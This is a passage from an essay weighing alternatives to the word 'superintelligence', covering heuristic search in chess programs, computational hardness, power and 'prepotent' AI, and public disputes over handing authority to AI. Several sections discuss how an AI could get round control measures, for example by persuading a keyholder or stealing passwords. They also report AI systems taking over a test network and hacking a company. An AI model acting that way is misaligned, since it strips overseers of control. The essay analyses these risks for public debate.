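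Jennings also argues that the word "superintelligence" encourages fatalism. If people expect a mind they can't comprehend, they may conclude that they can only hope it is friendly. If they expect familiar faults on a larger scale, they can study those faults and build systems to catch them. He doesn't test this prediction about how people react to words. The prospect of hundreds of millions of tireless workers could be just as discouraging. The new wording might also make people complacent, since they usually welcome upgrades. And if a machine can outplan everyone who tries to stop it, attributing its success to better hardware won't make it easier to stop.

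The hardware description is safest as a minimum. "At least as good as 10,000 engineers working at 50 times human speed" requires no theory of mind, and may be alarming enough without claims about incomprehensible thoughts. The speaker still has to say what the engineers are trying to achieve. "At least" also allows for systems that find better methods. Better methods can matter far more than speed, because even an extremely fast machine makes little progress on many problems if it has to check every possibility.

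## Describing superhuman AI as a shift from exhaustive to heuristic search

A speaker can describe a better method directly by saying how a program searches for answers. An exhaustive search checks every possibility, while a heuristic search checks only those that a rule of thumb or a learned judgement marks as promising. Slepnev's paperclip machine searches exhaustively, so a sceptic could fairly reply that no computer would ever finish checking every possible action. A program that searches heuristically doesn't have to check them all. The speaker can therefore replace "A superintelligent AI could outplan any government" with "A program that can pick out the few plans worth working through, from far more than anyone could check, could outplan any government."

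### Two ways to play chess

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described both exhaustive and heuristic search years before a computer first played a full game. In principle, a machine could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end. Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

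A practical program therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon suggested a formula that counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, and adjusts for things like weak pawns. The program picks the move that leaves it best off if its opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program.

Shannon described two types of chess program: type A, which examines every line of play to a fixed depth, and type B, which examines only selected lines. He expected type A to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean scoring about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes per move at a million positions a second. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one of his experiments a master chose a move after considering 44 positions.

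Later writers usually put the number of legal moves at about 35. The number of lines is the moves considered per turn raised to the power of the number of half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one player). The table compares a program that considers all 35 moves with one that keeps only the three that look best.

| | All 35 moves | Best 3 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Lines to examine 8 half-moves ahead | about 2.3 × 10¹² | 6,561 |
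| Depth reached by examining 2.3 × 10¹² lines | 8 half-moves | nearly 26 half-moves |
| Extra depth from a machine 1,000 times faster | about 2 half-moves | about 6 half-moves |

The last row is relevant to the hardware description. Faster chips help a program that checks everything only a little, because looking one half-move further ahead takes 35 times as much work. They help a selective program about three times as much. Better judgement therefore makes speed more useful, and describing a future AI only as faster leaves that out.

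A program that searches selectively may discard the best move. If it does so 5 per cent of the time at each half-move, it keeps the best line through eight half-moves only about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Shannon worried especially about moves that look terrible at first sight, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because these are often very strong.

Programmers can also save a lot of work without guessing. Suppose a program has found a move that leaves it at least a pawn ahead. It then considers a second move and finds that one reply wins its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they can't make that move any better. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always chooses a move as good as the one a full search would choose. At best it reduces the 2.3 trillion lines to about three million, but only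 if the program tries the strongest moves first. Programmers use rules of thumb to decide the order, and a bad guess only slows the search.

### From brute force to learned judgement

Chess programs first moved toward exhaustive search, although the word "shift" suggests that progress ran only in the other direction. Early programmers followed Shannon in preferring selective search. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, exhaustive (type A) programs overtook selective ones in the 1970s, when faster computers and better pruning made nearly exhaustive search practical. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second.

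David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind brought selective search back with AlphaZero, which they described in *Science* in 2018. They gave the program only the rules, and it learned by playing 44 million games against itself. Its neural network scores positions and estimates which moves are worth examining, two jobs for which Shannon had proposed formulas. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games of their 1,000-game match, lost 6 and drew the rest.

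That doesn't mean AlphaZero used a thousandth of the computing power, because running a large neural network on one position takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's scoring did, and DeepMind used specialised chips. The comparison does show that a program can win while looking at far fewer possibilities. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, so their program now combines very fast search with learned judgement.

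AlphaZero also used an enormous amount of computation in training before the match. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how training substitutes for search in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He found that a program trained with ten times as much computing power needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to be equally strong, until almost no search remained. Developers train the program once, and every copy then needs less computation for every move.

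Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind then removed search from play in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They used Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in positions from ten million games, then trained a neural network to predict the roughly 15 billion evaluations. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best, without working through any replies. It reached a fast-chess rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2300 against other programs. Stockfish had searched to produce the training data, so the network's quick evaluations condense a huge amount of earlier search. "Heuristic search" doesn't quite describe this program, because it chooses moves by heuristic with hardly any search.

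### Language models that take longer

Language models have moved partly in the opposite direction. Reasoning models write out their working, so they can try an approach, notice a mistake and try another. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop, which made it carry on. Its score on 30 problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent. That is only two more problems, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can work than of how much it helps.

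Research mathematics shows heuristic search on a much larger scale. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so in principle it could find any proof by generating every possible text and checking each one. But with 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families, after asking a model to attempt about 4,000 problems. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model used about three hours' worth of computing, on average, for each solution it found. No machine could go through 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts in three hours, or even in the lifetime of the universe, so the model must have been extremely good at avoiding useless ones.

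Its judgement also seems to differ from a human mathematician's. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on one of the problems it solved. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describing the proof's central construction as "alien craziness". She thought that a proof using a more natural construction might still exist. Her reaction makes it harder to defend describing such systems as doing the same thinking as humans, only faster.

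### What the search description gets across

This description is useful because it shows how one system can be better than another without being faster. The comparison between 6,561 lines and 2.3 trillion is easy to follow. It also doesn't require a view about whether the program thinks, so a speaker can avoid the choice Shannon described in 1950. He predicted that a skilful chess program would force people either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. McCarthy's joke that nobody calls it AI once it works suggests that people often narrowed their idea.

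But most listeners will need the chess example explained first. "Heuristic" is an unfamiliar word, and people who know it may have learned it from the psychology of bias, where it means a mental shortcut that leads people astray. "Rule of thumb" is plainer but makes the ability sound too crude to be dangerous, even though AlphaZero used it to beat a program that looked at a thousand times as many positions. "It can tell which options are worth checking" is probably the best short version, since it's ordinary English and doesn't belittle the ability.

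The description also suits problems with a clear score. A chess program learns within minutes whether its moves led to a win, and proof-checking software can reject a bad proof at once. A system trying to win over a suspicious official gets slower and less clear feedback, and can't replay the same conversation 44 million times. Success at chess or mathematics is therefore limited evidence about persuasion or political strategy. A speaker who infers one from the other has to explain how the system would get its practice.

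Kruel's complaint also applies to the word "heuristic". "It will invent nanotechnology by using its superhuman heuristics" is as empty as the same sentence with "intelligence". In AlphaZero's case, DeepMind could say where the judgement came from and measure it against Stockfish, but the judgement consists of millions of numbers inside a network, and nobody can write it down the way Kruel could write down quicksort.

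A search also needs a goal. In chess, the goal is checkmate, but "picks out the plans worth working through" doesn't specify what makes a plan worthwhile to the program. That gap is at least easy to notice, because "promising for what?" is a natural question.

### Talking about hardness instead

Keith Adams considers fears about superintelligence at best too hard to falsify to justify extreme measures. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) prefers to discuss problems rather than the system solving them, and recommends the vocabulary of computational complexity theory, which studies how many steps and how much memory a problem requires as it gets larger. Its results hold for any ordinary computer and every possible method of solving a problem, including methods nobody has thought of.

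An efficient method, in this theory, is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem with 100 items, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Adams gives three examples of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method:

- finding the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns home
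- deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true
- packing the most valuable set of items into a bag that can hold only a certain weight

In their standard forms, these problems are NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a computer can check a proposed answer efficiently, and that an efficient method for solving any one of them would give an efficient method for every problem whose answers can be checked efficiently. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists. Nearly all experts think it doesn't (P ≠ NP).

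Adams proposes that people who want barriers around AI should build them from hard problems, as cryptographers do. For example, a laboratory's machines could obey only orders with a digital signature, which takes a secret key to produce. To forge a signature without the key, an AI would have to solve a problem that experts believe is intractable, and being clever wouldn't help. Adams adds that hard problems are so common in nature that AIs will be limited by them anyway, just as people are.

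This vocabulary helps a sceptic challenge stories that grant a machine unlimited powers of calculation, because it prompts questions that talk of intelligence doesn't. In Kruel's example, an AI invents nanotechnology. As far as anyone knows, calculating exactly how a group of molecules will behave becomes exponentially harder as the group grows. So the sceptic can ask whether the AI would rely on approximations or on laboratory experiments, how accurate the approximations would be, and how long the experiments would take.

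Adams overstates how much has been proved, though. He contrasts the "settled theorems" of complexity theory with what he calls vibes about intelligence, but the theorem about the shortest tour shows only that finding one is as hard as the other problems in its class. Adams himself notes that nobody has proved the conjecture that no efficient method exists.

### Worst cases and typical cases

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern disputes every step of the argument that Adams's conclusion depends on. The argument is that the tasks that matter are computationally hard, so even the best system can solve only slightly larger versions of them than its rivals can. Solving those larger versions brings only slightly greater gains, and small gains have small consequences.

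The theorems usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer in every case. Real tasks seldom demand that. A list of 85,900 cities has more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible tours, yet researchers have found the shortest one. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from closing that gap.

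The theory also leaves out constant factors by design. Two programs can both take exponential time while one runs a million times faster than the other, and two generals can both fall far short of perfect strategy while one beats the other every time. Gwern quotes an earlier remark by Aaronson that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem, as long as they had "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people. In chess, for example, computers have beaten the best humans for decades, though nobody has come close to solving the game.

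Small advantages also add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with a 2016 chess program's 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−476/400)), or about 94 per cent. If no games are drawn, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time.

Gwern uses the same approach against the futurist Ramez Naam, who argued that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. Naam reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself (√2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71). Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100 per cent. This exposes a flaw in Naam's model but doesn't rule out diminishing returns. Gwern accepts that possibility, but argues that diminishing returns needn't prevent a machine from ending up far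 above humans.

One commenter under *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, defended complexity theory as a decent guide, especially when its results concern approximate answers to average cases. That seems a fair compromise. If a problem is hard, we have reason to doubt that a machine will solve it perfectly, but little evidence about whether the machine will do better than people.

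Cryptography is Adams's best example because its designers look for problems that seem hard for nearly every randomly chosen key, not just in the worst case. A code that was secure for only one key in a billion would be useless. Attackers usually bypass the mathematics. Gwern lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, including intercepting computers in the post to add hardware, tapping cables and stealing keys. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's practice network even though the network encrypted or signed its internal traffic. In the laboratory example, an AI that couldn't forge a signature might persuade somebody who holds the key.

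### The results of autumn 2026

Six months after Adams published his essay, AI systems themselves began to settle questions about hardness. Their first results confirmed some limits and overturned others.

Moshkovitz's problem was the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October. The result concerns approximate answers, so it partly answers Gwern. One problem it covers is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A long-known efficient method guarantees about 88 per cent of the best possible number. The proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more in every case is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the problems on Adams's list. Adams can therefore say that approximation doesn't always make a hard problem tractable. But the guarantee has to cover even the worst networks, and a program may do much better on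 ordinary ones.

The same release included a faster way to multiply whole numbers than most experts thought possible. The method children learn takes about *n*² steps to multiply two *n*-digit numbers, and mathematicians had reduced this to about *n* log *n*. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, says that experts widely believed this was the best possible, and remarks that most of OpenAI's other results "were at least supposed to be true". The new method takes only about *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999 steps, though the number of nines is approximate. For numbers a billion binary digits long, that change alone would save less than one step in a trillion, so it won't speed up multiplication in practice. But it shows that experts were wrong to treat the lack of a better method as a sign that none existed.

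A more serious challenge to Adams's argument came on 26 October, when OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a version of Adams's problem about logical formulas. It says that on the hardest formulas, any method's work must grow by at least some fixed factor greater than 1 with each added variable. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* slightly overstates this as the claim that some problems can be solved only by trying nearly every combination. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false, but a method from 1999 needs only about (4/3)¹⁰⁰ attempts, or three trillion. The models found methods for which the growth factor keeps shrinking towards 1.

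Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* explains that hundreds of papers in fields from databases to computational biology had relied on the hypothesis. Many of them used it to argue that particular problems have no fast solution, and those arguments have now lost their basis. The refutation has no practical effect for now. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Gwern's warning that a theoretical barrier may not stop anyone in practice also applies in reverse, since removing the barrier may not help anyone.

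P versus NP remains open, because the new methods still take more than any fixed power of *n* steps. Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. He raised it to 96 per cent after Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November. They showed that no reasonably small number of additions and multiplications can calculate a quantity called the permanent.

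The permanent result is the kind of limit Adams wanted, because it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. OpenAI soon added another, for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Doubling the width and height of two square tables multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method, and many mathematicians had hoped to reduce that factor to almost 4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof that the exponent is 9/4, which means the factor is about 4.8 for large tables and no method can do substantially better. This limit applies to AI itself, because most of the work in running neural networks is matrix multiplication. However, it only limits how the work grows with the size of the tables, not how capable a system can be.

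Adams was right that there are things no machine can do efficiently, and the 2026 proofs have confirmed some of them. But his proposed barriers would mostly have to rest on conjectures, since nobody has proved that practical codes are secure. He wrote in April that serious people were mostly not worried that AI would make cryptography obsolete. By November Aaronson was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI companies had unpublished breakthroughs in cryptography, according to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026), though he hadn't seen any details. Even if that rumour is wrong, AI systems now find flaws in experts' beliefs about hardness that the experts had missed for decades, and a barrier built on problems believed to be hard would only work if the AI it contained didn't find another.

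## Talking about power instead of intelligence

Several writers think that arguments about advanced AI should be about power from the start. Power here means the ability to change one's surroundings, including through money, tools, authority and other people. For example, an AI that can't forge a digital signature can still get its orders obeyed if the person who holds the signing key gives the AI that key. These writers would replace "A superintelligent AI could take over a country" with "An AI system could come to control so much of a country's money, computers and officials that nobody there could overrule it."

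### Splitting capability from power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for talking about power instead of intelligence in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They complain that "the slippery concepts of 'intelligence' and 'superintelligence'" have clouded people's reasoning, and they propose splitting intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They argue that power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters for AI's effects.

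Narayanan and Kapoor think humans gained their power more through tools than through brains. People today have much the same brains as people 20,000 years ago, but they can cure infections and destroy cities. This counts against Leahy's remark that humans control the planet because of their intelligence, since for most of their history humans had that intelligence and controlled very little. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider AI one more tool, so they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who have its help.

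Narayanan and Kapoor's policy follows from separating intelligence from power. Many safety researchers assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining much power, for example by giving a program only the access its job requires and cutting it off automatically when it misbehaves. A program that can design any drug has no power over patients until a regulator approves the drug and a factory makes it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so that a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

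They want governments to focus on how people use AI, to reduce uncertainty about it, and to build resilience, which roughly means the ability to absorb harm and adapt. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be uncontrollable, because these could do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The law review site Jotwell points out that their argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

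External limits work only if the system can't get round them, and inside a computer network the limits are software. Whoever has the chief administrator's password has the administrator's authority, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained that authority in AISI's practice network. Outside tests, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. A court or a drug regulator is a better barrier, because learning a password doesn't give anyone a judge's authority.

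### Where the tools came from

A reply published in May 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, asks how people developed technology if not through intelligence. It treats intelligence as necessary for power but not sufficient. That fits the history better than saying intelligence is irrelevant or that it is enough on its own. Humans took a very long time to produce steam engines, but chimpanzees had just as long and produced none. The delay is also a poor guide to AI, which doesn't have to invent writing or metalworking before it can start. It learns from what people have already written and can use the tools they have built.

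The reply also objects to comparing AI with "people acting with the help of AI". If the human side gets every new AI as a tool, AI can never pull ahead, whatever it learns to do. This can hide how little the human contributes, as it did in chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted contests in which a human and a computer played as a team, and argued for years that such teams beat the strongest computers. By about 2013, according to the reply, the human contributed nothing. The team still couldn't be worse than the computer, but only because the human could accept every move it suggested.

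Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation, and they expect few real tasks to be like that. They predict that even advanced AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The reply argues that both predictions have already proved false or soon will, and gives protein structure as another area where humans were nowhere near the limit. Human predictions had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

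The prediction about persuasion matters most here because a system that could persuade people better than any trained team could acquire authority that nobody meant to give it. It would also make limits that depend on people saying no much weaker.

### Stalin and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts being asked what intelligence is. He said it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that, by that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

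This is the circular definition again, under which Stalin's intelligence can't explain his success. Patel tries defining intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts and mentally rotating shapes. But he writes that "the physicists are not running the world," and the most powerful people are not the best at these things.

Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives its president a lot of authority. Games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers deliberately isolated strategic reasoning from everything else. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, and doubts only that training AI on jobs like coding will give it much power.

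Intelligence can matter a great deal even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Suppose, for example, that power and intelligence both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.3. A person with one-in-a-million power is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power, and would be expected to be about 1.4 above average in intelligence (0.3 × 4.75). That is an IQ of about 121, which roughly one person in 13 exceeds. So a dictator who was clever but not a genius is weak evidence against the importance of intelligence.

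The same numbers don't support the idea that intelligence alone would be enough. A person would have to be nearly 16 standard deviations above average in intelligence for us to expect one-in-a-million power from that alone. No such person has ever lived, so we can't learn from data about people whether the pattern continues that far.

### Automated firms and cooperating copies

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking humanity. He draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to how well a country does, because clever societies cooperate and save more. (Richer countries also have better schools, which raise test scores, so part of the link probably runs from wealth to IQ.) Patel's example is Richard Trevithick,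 who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

Suppose a haulage company has AI do its planning, pricing and negotiating. It charges less than its rivals, wins their customers and buys their lorries. The rivals have to automate too or close. In ten years, machines could be making most of the industry's decisions, even though nobody was deceived and customers only chose the cheaper quote.

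The readers who replied to Patel thought his point about groups made AI more worrying. People have to combine different talents to get anything large done, and one person is seldom both a physicist and a politician. One commenter suggested that an AI with the right training could have a great physicist's understanding and Trump's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Another, on Patel's blog post, observed that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and share its memories.

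This answers the claim that clever individuals rarely rule, but Patel's point about authority still stands. Ten thousand brilliant copies would have no votes, and no police officer would have to obey them. They would have to earn money, hire people, steal passwords or win somebody's trust, and the reply doesn't explain how well they would succeed. It also assumes that the copies want the same thing. Patel's firms would start with an advantage, since the law already lets companies own property and sign contracts, but their human shareholders could still dismiss the machines, at least in principle.

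### Corporations, churches and democracies

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a talk on 19 November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collectives such as corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, according to Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. All of these can do things that no individual can. One of his examples is *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement in factories. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, so that each worker could improve one part of it without anyone having to understand how to make the entire car.

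Weyl's examples help a listener who can't imagine a powerful thing without a mind, because they show power that people could recognize without asking whether its holder was conscious. In 1764 the English East India Company's army defeated the Mughal emperor's side in battle. The next year he granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it went on to rule much of India.

But calling a company or a religion superintelligent doesn't address the worries of people who fear superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because they fear something that doesn't exist yet. The comparison also hides an important difference. Every existing corporation and government depends on people, who can strike or refuse to shoot, while copies of one program might all obey.

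Weyl similarly worries that engineers who picture AI as a separate, autonomous machine build dangerous systems, because a system cut off from people lacks the feedback that would keep it stable. He proposes building AI that connects people and extends what they can do together. This is advice about which systems to build, and it doesn't cover what to call an autonomous system if someone builds one.

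### Prepotent AI

Andrew Critch and David Krueger coined a term for it in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions:

- The change would be at least as large as everything humans have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
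- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if they all agreed that they wanted to.

The definition of prepotent AI doesn't mention intelligence, goals or a mind. Slepnev's paperclip machine would qualify, but so might a swarm of simple self-copying machines that no one would call clever. A brilliant system that people could always switch off would not qualify. Critch and Krueger also distinguish power from harm, using "misaligned prepotent AI" for a prepotent system whose deployment humanity wouldn't survive.

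A prepotent AI is, by definition, one that nobody can stop. The wording makes this so obvious that it is unlikely to mislead anyone. The open question is whether people will build one. It would be difficult to tell before deployment whether they had, because the definition is about what happens afterward.

The term "prepotent" is narrower than it looks because it only covers AI that people couldn't stop even if they all agreed to. If automated firms ran the whole economy but people could still shut them down by all acting at once, that economy wouldn't be prepotent. In practice, people never all act at once, and each country would fear being the only one to give up its machines, so people could lose control for good without ever having built a prepotent AI.

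The term "prepotent" hasn't caught on. The executives and essayists who argued about AI and power in 2026 talked about "superintelligence", "control" and "handover" instead. "Prepotent" is a rare word, and people who don't know it are more likely to think it's a misprint than to understand it as a warning. Writers who want a label based on power can say "takeover-capable AI", which most people will roughly understand at once.

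### Authority that people give away

People might give an AI power willingly, whereas "takeover" suggests that it would have to seize it. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about this possibility. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. By her account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think that once AI is shown to prevent disasters better than any person can, it becomes irrational or even unethical to keep it out of the decision. Supporters of this view compare it to the argument that people should let self-driving cars drive once statistics show that they are safer.

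Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. Amodei had told *The New York Times* in February that people would want AI to take over decisions that lives and safety depend on. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

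Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always claimed that it makes better decisions. In his post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He thought Axios had confused governing with doing a particular job from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

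So none of these executives publicly defended letting AI govern. Their statements leave open where a job ends and governing begins. Consider the claim "A superintelligent AI could seize control of the hospitals." In the language of power, one version is this:

Hospitals could let an AI system decide which patients to treat first because its choices save more lives than doctors' choices do. After twenty years, no doctor would know how to take over the job again.

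Each step is reasonable, and the system needn't deceive anyone or want anything. A sceptic who doubts that a machine could outwit a government still has reason to worry, because this argument, unlike the usual one about risk, doesn't require the machine to win a contest.

Keeping a human formally in charge may not help much. If an official has to approve 10,000 of the system's decisions in an eight-hour day, each one gets less than three seconds. The system then has most of the power, even though the official still has the authority. On a larger scale, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand the finance and politics that govern their lives.

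Competition could push people in the same direction. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that the organisations that give more of themselves to machines have been the ones that succeed. Zvi thinks that every plan for avoiding a handover is at least as doomed as the handover itself, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman disagree. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, they propose to keep building smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The phrase "relative to people" matters because whether anyone can overrule a system depends on people's capabilities as well as the system's.

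### A political word

Talking about power also makes it easy to sound as if you have a position when you don't. According to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei complained that rival executives repeat slogans like "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the complaint applies to anyone who uses such phrases, and the remedy is to avoid them and say specifically what they mean. If a company promises to keep humans in control, we can ask who can switch the system off, how long that would take, and what would stop working.

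"Power" describes what is at stake better than "intelligence" does, but it doesn't explain how a system would become powerful. "The AI will defeat us because it is so powerful" fails Kruel's magic test as badly as the version with "superintelligent". The speaker still has to discuss capabilities, as Krakovna recommends, and explain which of them would get the system money, passwords or followers. Capabilities are also easier to measure in advance. AISI could test whether Astra can break into a network before anyone relied on the answer, but no laboratory test shows how many officials will obey a system in ten years.

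"Power" can also mean electricity. Castro's article on the dispute cites a survey in which 77 per cent of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity costs, so a newcomer who sees "AI power" in a headline may well expect a story about the grid.

A more serious problem is that talking about power suggests ambition, because the word mostly brings to mind people who wanted power, such as Stalin. A listener may therefore take "AI could gain power over us" to mean that machines crave power, and reply that a program has no cravings. Turner listed "power-seeking" as a suspect term for a related reason. The hospital example avoids this misunderstanding because the hospitals are the ones acting. Similarly, "The ministry gave the system the final say over benefits, and can no longer run the office without it" describes a loss of power without attributing a motive to the machine.

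## Keeping the word, with a definition or a qualifier

Every replacement so far needs some explanation before someone new to it can use it, so a speaker could spend the same effort explaining "intelligence". Yudkowsky once thought "really powerful optimization process" was more accurate, but he has returned to the ordinary word. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use it throughout their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which warns that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into prediction (foreseeing what will happen) and steering (bringing about chosen outcomes).

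### Naming something before explaining it

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an answer to readers in the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains explains the difference, and a name for it is useful even though nobody can yet say exactly what it is. People likewise made fire long before they understood combustion, and a forest fire can burn someone who knows no chemistry.

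This is a good reply to people who dismiss the risk because nobody has defined intelligence properly. It helps less with forecasting, because people before chemistry knew that fire spreads quickly through dry grass from watching it happen, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence the way a physicist might define an engine. An engine is anything that turns some other form of energy into motion. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles all qualify, though they have very little else in common. Similarly, the stock market predicts share prices better than almost any individual, and Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate, but neither works like a brain. Like Slepnev, Yudkowsky and Soares don't mind if a critic says that a machine that works differently from people isn't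 truly intelligent.

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* treats that term as harder to define than "intelligence", and acknowledges that it can't define generality formally. It suggests asking how much a system can learn instead of how much it knows. In its example, two people move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town.

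Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that abilities don't add up to a single score. The supplement's answer, in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, is that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no fact about who is smarter, but if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it's silly to call them equal. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such comparisons are never possible, but it doesn't settle who would win a conflict, because the first sibling's one better skill might decide it.

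### How to score a prediction

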